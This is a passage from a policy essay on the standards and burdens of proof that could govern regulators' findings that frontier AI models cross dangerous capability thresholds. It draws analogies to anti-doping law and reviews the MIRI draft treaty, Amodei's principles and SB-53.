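The simplest law would apply the balance of probabilities to everything, but that standard treats a wrong finding and a missed one as equally bad, which they seldom are. Such a law would let a company publish a model that was 45% likely to be able to guide a weapon-maker, and let a regulator ruin a company that was 45% likely to be innocent. In its favour, judges and regulators already know how to use the standard, and treating the two mistakes as equally bad is a reasonable starting point when people can't agree on which is worse. There is also a precedent in sport for applying it to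 organisations such as developers, because WADA has to meet only this standard to prove that a signatory, also an organisation, broke its rules.

Comfortable satisfaction would protect companies better from wrongful penalties. Arbitrators from different legal systems have applied it to laboratory data, witnesses and circumstantial evidence. The *Cesare* panel insisted on good-quality evidence, a requirement that would also suit AI because many tests are new and few outsiders have repeated them.

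The standard puts too much weight on avoiding false findings when the public is in danger. If it requires a probability of about 80%, it implies that a false finding is four times as bad as a missed violation, which is hard to defend when a panel is deciding whether to stop the release of a dangerous model. The panel couldn't solve this by taking the danger into account, because Article 3.1 always requires more than a balance of probabilities, so the panel could never act on a 10% suspicion, however great the danger.

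Requiring "clear and convincing evidence" would probably make little difference, since American judges in the surveys equated it with a probability of roughly 60% to 75%. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would make a large difference, and the case for it is strongest when the consequences are severe and irreversible, such as prison for an executive or a military attack on a foreign data centre. A state that bombed a data centre when it was 80% sure of the finding would have a one-in-five chance of having acted on a false one.

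But a regulator could rarely meet the criminal standard before the harm happened. A developer can nearly always argue that the model succeeded on a test by luck or that the task was easier than a real attack, and it can challenge the test itself, as Veerpalu did. It also holds most of the other evidence. If a regulator needed near-certainty to stop a release, a cynical company would have a reason to run few tests and keep few records.

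### Making the developer prove it

The law could instead require the developer to show that its model is below the threshold. The developer has the model, the test results and the staff who understand them. If it didn't test properly or lost its records, it would fail to prove its case, whereas under the ordinary rule the regulator would fail to prove its own.

Other dangerous industries work this way. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of American nuclear regulation, which requires a reactor's designer to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. In the government-run AI project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, technical teams would have to present a safety case to a board before training a model, using it internally or giving it access to new systems. If they couldn't make the case, the work would stop.

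A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues list three common arguments: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, and that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Only the first shows that a model is below a capability threshold. A law that accepted only that argument would block a dangerous model even if it were well guarded, so the duty should probably allow a developer to prove instead that its safeguards are good enough.

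The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is. Anterola and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models improved experts' scores on biological protocols. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the scores to 1.97 times the level without it, just short of a limit of 2 fixed in advance. The company gave no confidence interval. This evidence would not have been enough for a regulator to prove that the model had crossed the limit, or for Anthropic to prove that it hadn't.

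Companies have sometimes put the burden of proof on themselves. Anthropic did so when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" biological capability as a precaution.

Moving the burden of proof to the developer leaves open how convinced the tribunal must be. In the earlier example, a model's failure in a badly run test made it about 71% likely that the model lacked the ability, and failure in a better test made it about 95% likely. The badly run test would be enough if the developer only had to show that its model was more likely than not below the threshold, but the developer would need the better test if it had to make the tribunal 80% sure.

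The main objection is that some developers may be unable to prove that a safe model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. For such models, the duty would work as a ban until the science improved. Some people want such a ban, but lawmakers should decide on it openly rather than let it follow from a rule about evidence.

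### Matching the standard to the measure

A law could also set a different standard for each thing that a regulator might do. Based on the costs above, it might look like this:

| Measure | Who bears the burden | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Further testing by outsiders | The regulator | A specific reason for concern, even if a crossing is only 5% likely |
| A temporary halt with an end date | The regulator | A substantial chance of a crossing, lower if the release would be irreversible |
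| Ending the halt early | The developer | That the model is below the threshold or the safeguards are adequate |
| A heavy fine or a ban from the industry | The regulator | A violation, to the tribunal's comfortable satisfaction |
| Prison | The prosecutor | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt |

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar system based on seniority and votes instead of probabilities. Any employee could immediately stop a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. They might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams thought the threat was credible, the board would take over a few hours later. The board could make reversible, lower-risk decisions by a simple majority, but would need a larger majority to let a model past a checkpoint.

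This approach protects the public early without punishing anyone on weak evidence. But people outside the process may not notice which standard the regulator applied, just as readers of the European Union's statement on Kafr Zeita may have missed the words "reasonable grounds". If customers and investors read a temporary halt as a verdict, it does some of the damage of a penalty, and C_F is higher than the loss from a month's delay.

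### Rivals and honest testers

A company could exploit a low standard by reporting its competitors. A tribunal can partly counter this by considering the likelihood ratio. A rival has a reason to complain whether or not the model is dangerous, so the complaint alone barely changes the odds that it is. The regulator should require supporting evidence, such as a test that others can repeat.

If every advanced model already has a 6% chance of being over the threshold, a regulator using a 5% standard could halt any of them without any evidence, and might choose the ones whose makers it disliked. In that case, it would be fairer to require the same test of every such model, without accusing anyone.

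Employees may also misuse a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could sabotage a project while claiming to be concerned about safety, and would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. A more cautious version would let staff only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would review quickly. That might be too slow if a model could escape control within minutes.

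A low standard can also penalize a developer for testing thoroughly. If a developer runs ten independent tests on a safe model, and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18%, compared with 2% for a developer that runs only one test. If any alarm led to a halt, the more careful developer would face about nine times the risk of a needless halt.

To avoid this, the regulator should weigh all the results together, including the reassuring ones, and treat missing tests as a reason for a halt. It should also require a minimum set of tests from outside evaluators, so that a company can't escape a finding by not testing for the capability.

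### One disputed finding under each option

Suppose a law prohibits the public release of any model that succeeds at a certain cyberattack more than half the time. An outside evaluator records 14 successes in 20 trials. Before the test, the tribunal put the chance that the model was over the threshold at 10%, based on earlier models' results. By the earlier calculation, the test raises that chance to about 73%.

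The regulator then produces a message from one of the developer's engineers, written two weeks before the test, saying that the model "usually" completed the attack. The developer replies that the engineer meant an easier version of the attack. The tribunal decides that an engineer would be twice as likely to write this about a model over the threshold as about one below it. The odds therefore double, from 2.7 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1, and the probability that the model is over the threshold rises to 84%.

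| Option | After the test (73%) | After the test and the message (84%) |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities (above 50%) | Crossed | Crossed |
| Comfortable satisfaction (taken as 80%) | Not proved | Crossed |
| Clear and convincing evidence (taken as 75%) | Not proved | Crossed |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (taken as 90%) | Not proved | Not proved |
| Duty on the developer | Developer loses | Developer loses |
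| Different standards (5% for a halt, 75% for a penalty) | Halt, no penalty | Halt and penalty |

Under comfortable satisfaction, the release of a dangerous model depends on one ambiguous message. The tribunal would at least want to hear from the engineer, and the company could keep selling the model in the meantime. If the halt and the penalty had different standards, the halt would come before anyone found the message, and the message would affect only the penalty.

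The penalty might still fail if the law punished only companies that knew their model was over the threshold. The message is also evidence that the company knew, but the tribunal would have to be sure enough of both facts together. If it thought the company was 85% likely to have known, assuming the model was over the threshold, the probability of a knowing violation would be 84% × 85%, or about 71%, which is below the 75% needed for a penalty.

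A developer with the burden of proof would struggle to meet it, because its model is now only 16% likely to be below the threshold. To make the tribunal 80% sure that the model was below it, the developer would need new evidence about 22 times as likely to come from a model below the threshold as from one above it. A failure in the badly run test from the earlier example would be only about two and a half times as likely to come from a model below the threshold.

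All these results depend on the 10% starting point. If the tribunal had started at 1%, the same test and message would have raised its estimate to only 33%, and the developer would have won even on the balance of probabilities. If it had started at 50%, its estimate would have reached 98%, enough to meet the criminal standard. The lawyers might therefore argue more about the starting point than about the standard. A law could reduce that argument by specifying which earlier models the tribunal should use for comparison.

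### What the proposals require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that AI could escape human control, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and supervise those above 10²².

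Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their main prohibition therefore depends on a quantity that inspectors can measure, and they note that numerical limits in treaties prevent disputes about interpretation. One of their examples is the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

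They don't state a general standard of proof, but several of the articles deal with evidence:

| Measure in the MIRI draft | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Treating unauthorised training over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence | No further proof, because the draft assumes that aim |
| Starting a supervised training run | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
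| Pausing a supervised run | Signs of "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" |
| Switching off AI chips | A judgement that inspectors can't get enough assurance about their use |
| Inspecting a suspected site | "Credible information" and the consent of the Executive Council |
| Sanctions or loss of hardware | A decision by the Executive Council that a violation occurred |
| Sabotage or military action | "Credible evidence" of activity aimed at superintelligence |

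Much of this matches the standard of proof to the measure being taken. A worrying sign is enough for a pause, and the rule on chips resembles the IAEA's finding that it is "not able to verify" a state's compliance. A government that wants to train a large model has to satisfy the inspectors, who may refuse if it doesn't give them enough access to the data. To limit abuse, the draft also caps inspections at 20 a year in any one country, unless the council changes the cap.

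The rule on force is much harder to defend. A state needs "credible information" to get an inspection and "credible evidence" to bomb a data centre, and the draft doesn't explain the difference. Scher and colleagues require force to be a necessary and proportionate last resort, and the council reviews each attack afterwards. They reason that missing a violation would be extremely dangerous, because a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. But a mistaken attack on a nuclear power could also kill millions, and a later review can't reverse the deaths.

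The council would also be a poor substitute for a court. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself, whatever the standard of proof.

Proposals for national laws also leave the question open. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for American legislation. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and would be subject to any such law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the main passage on enforcement. The government could block a release, or even internal training, that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", provided it followed a "well-defined administrative process". The passage doesn't specify how convinced officials must be or who bears the burden of proof.

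The word "risk" may lower the standard without anyone saying so. If a 5% chance that a model can help make a weapon is an unacceptable risk, the government has to prove only that the chance exists, not that the model has the ability. It could meet a demanding standard of proof on that question and still be acting on what amounts to a suspicion that the model can help.

Amodei's other principles would make the facts easier to establish. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test frontier models, and evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. Anthropic also says it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to improve future models. A fixed wait for every model doesn't depend on a finding, so a rival can't trigger it and a company can't avoid it by testing less.

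According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei would rather block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards than limit computing power. A tribunal would then have to rule on both the capability and the safeguards, and the burden of proof could fall on a different party for each. Parekh also describes an OpenAI essay from the same day, which calls for shared limits on AI capability that would rise only as safeguards are proven. This seems to place a duty on developers, but the essay gives no role to government, so it isn't clear who would have to be convinced.

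California's SB-53 penalizes companies that break their own safety frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Many of the frameworks contain phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". A regulator can't prove, under any standard of proof, that a company broke a promise that leaves it free to do as it likes.

None of these proposals adopts comfortable satisfaction, so the argument for using it in AI relies on analogy. The analogy is strongest for a serious charge against a person, such as an executive who faces an industry ban for hiding test results. Such a case resembles the professional misconduct cases to which WADA compares its standard. The analogy is weaker for a company, because WADA uses the balance of probabilities against organisations.

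The case for requiring comfortable satisfaction is weakest when the decision is whether to halt an AI model. An athlete who tests positive for a steroid is suspended long before any panel is comfortably satisfied that she committed a violation, and she has to produce evidence herself to get the suspension lifted early. AI rules that copied the doping rules would therefore impose the halt first, require the developer to produce evidence to lift it early, and apply comfortable satisfaction only to the final finding.
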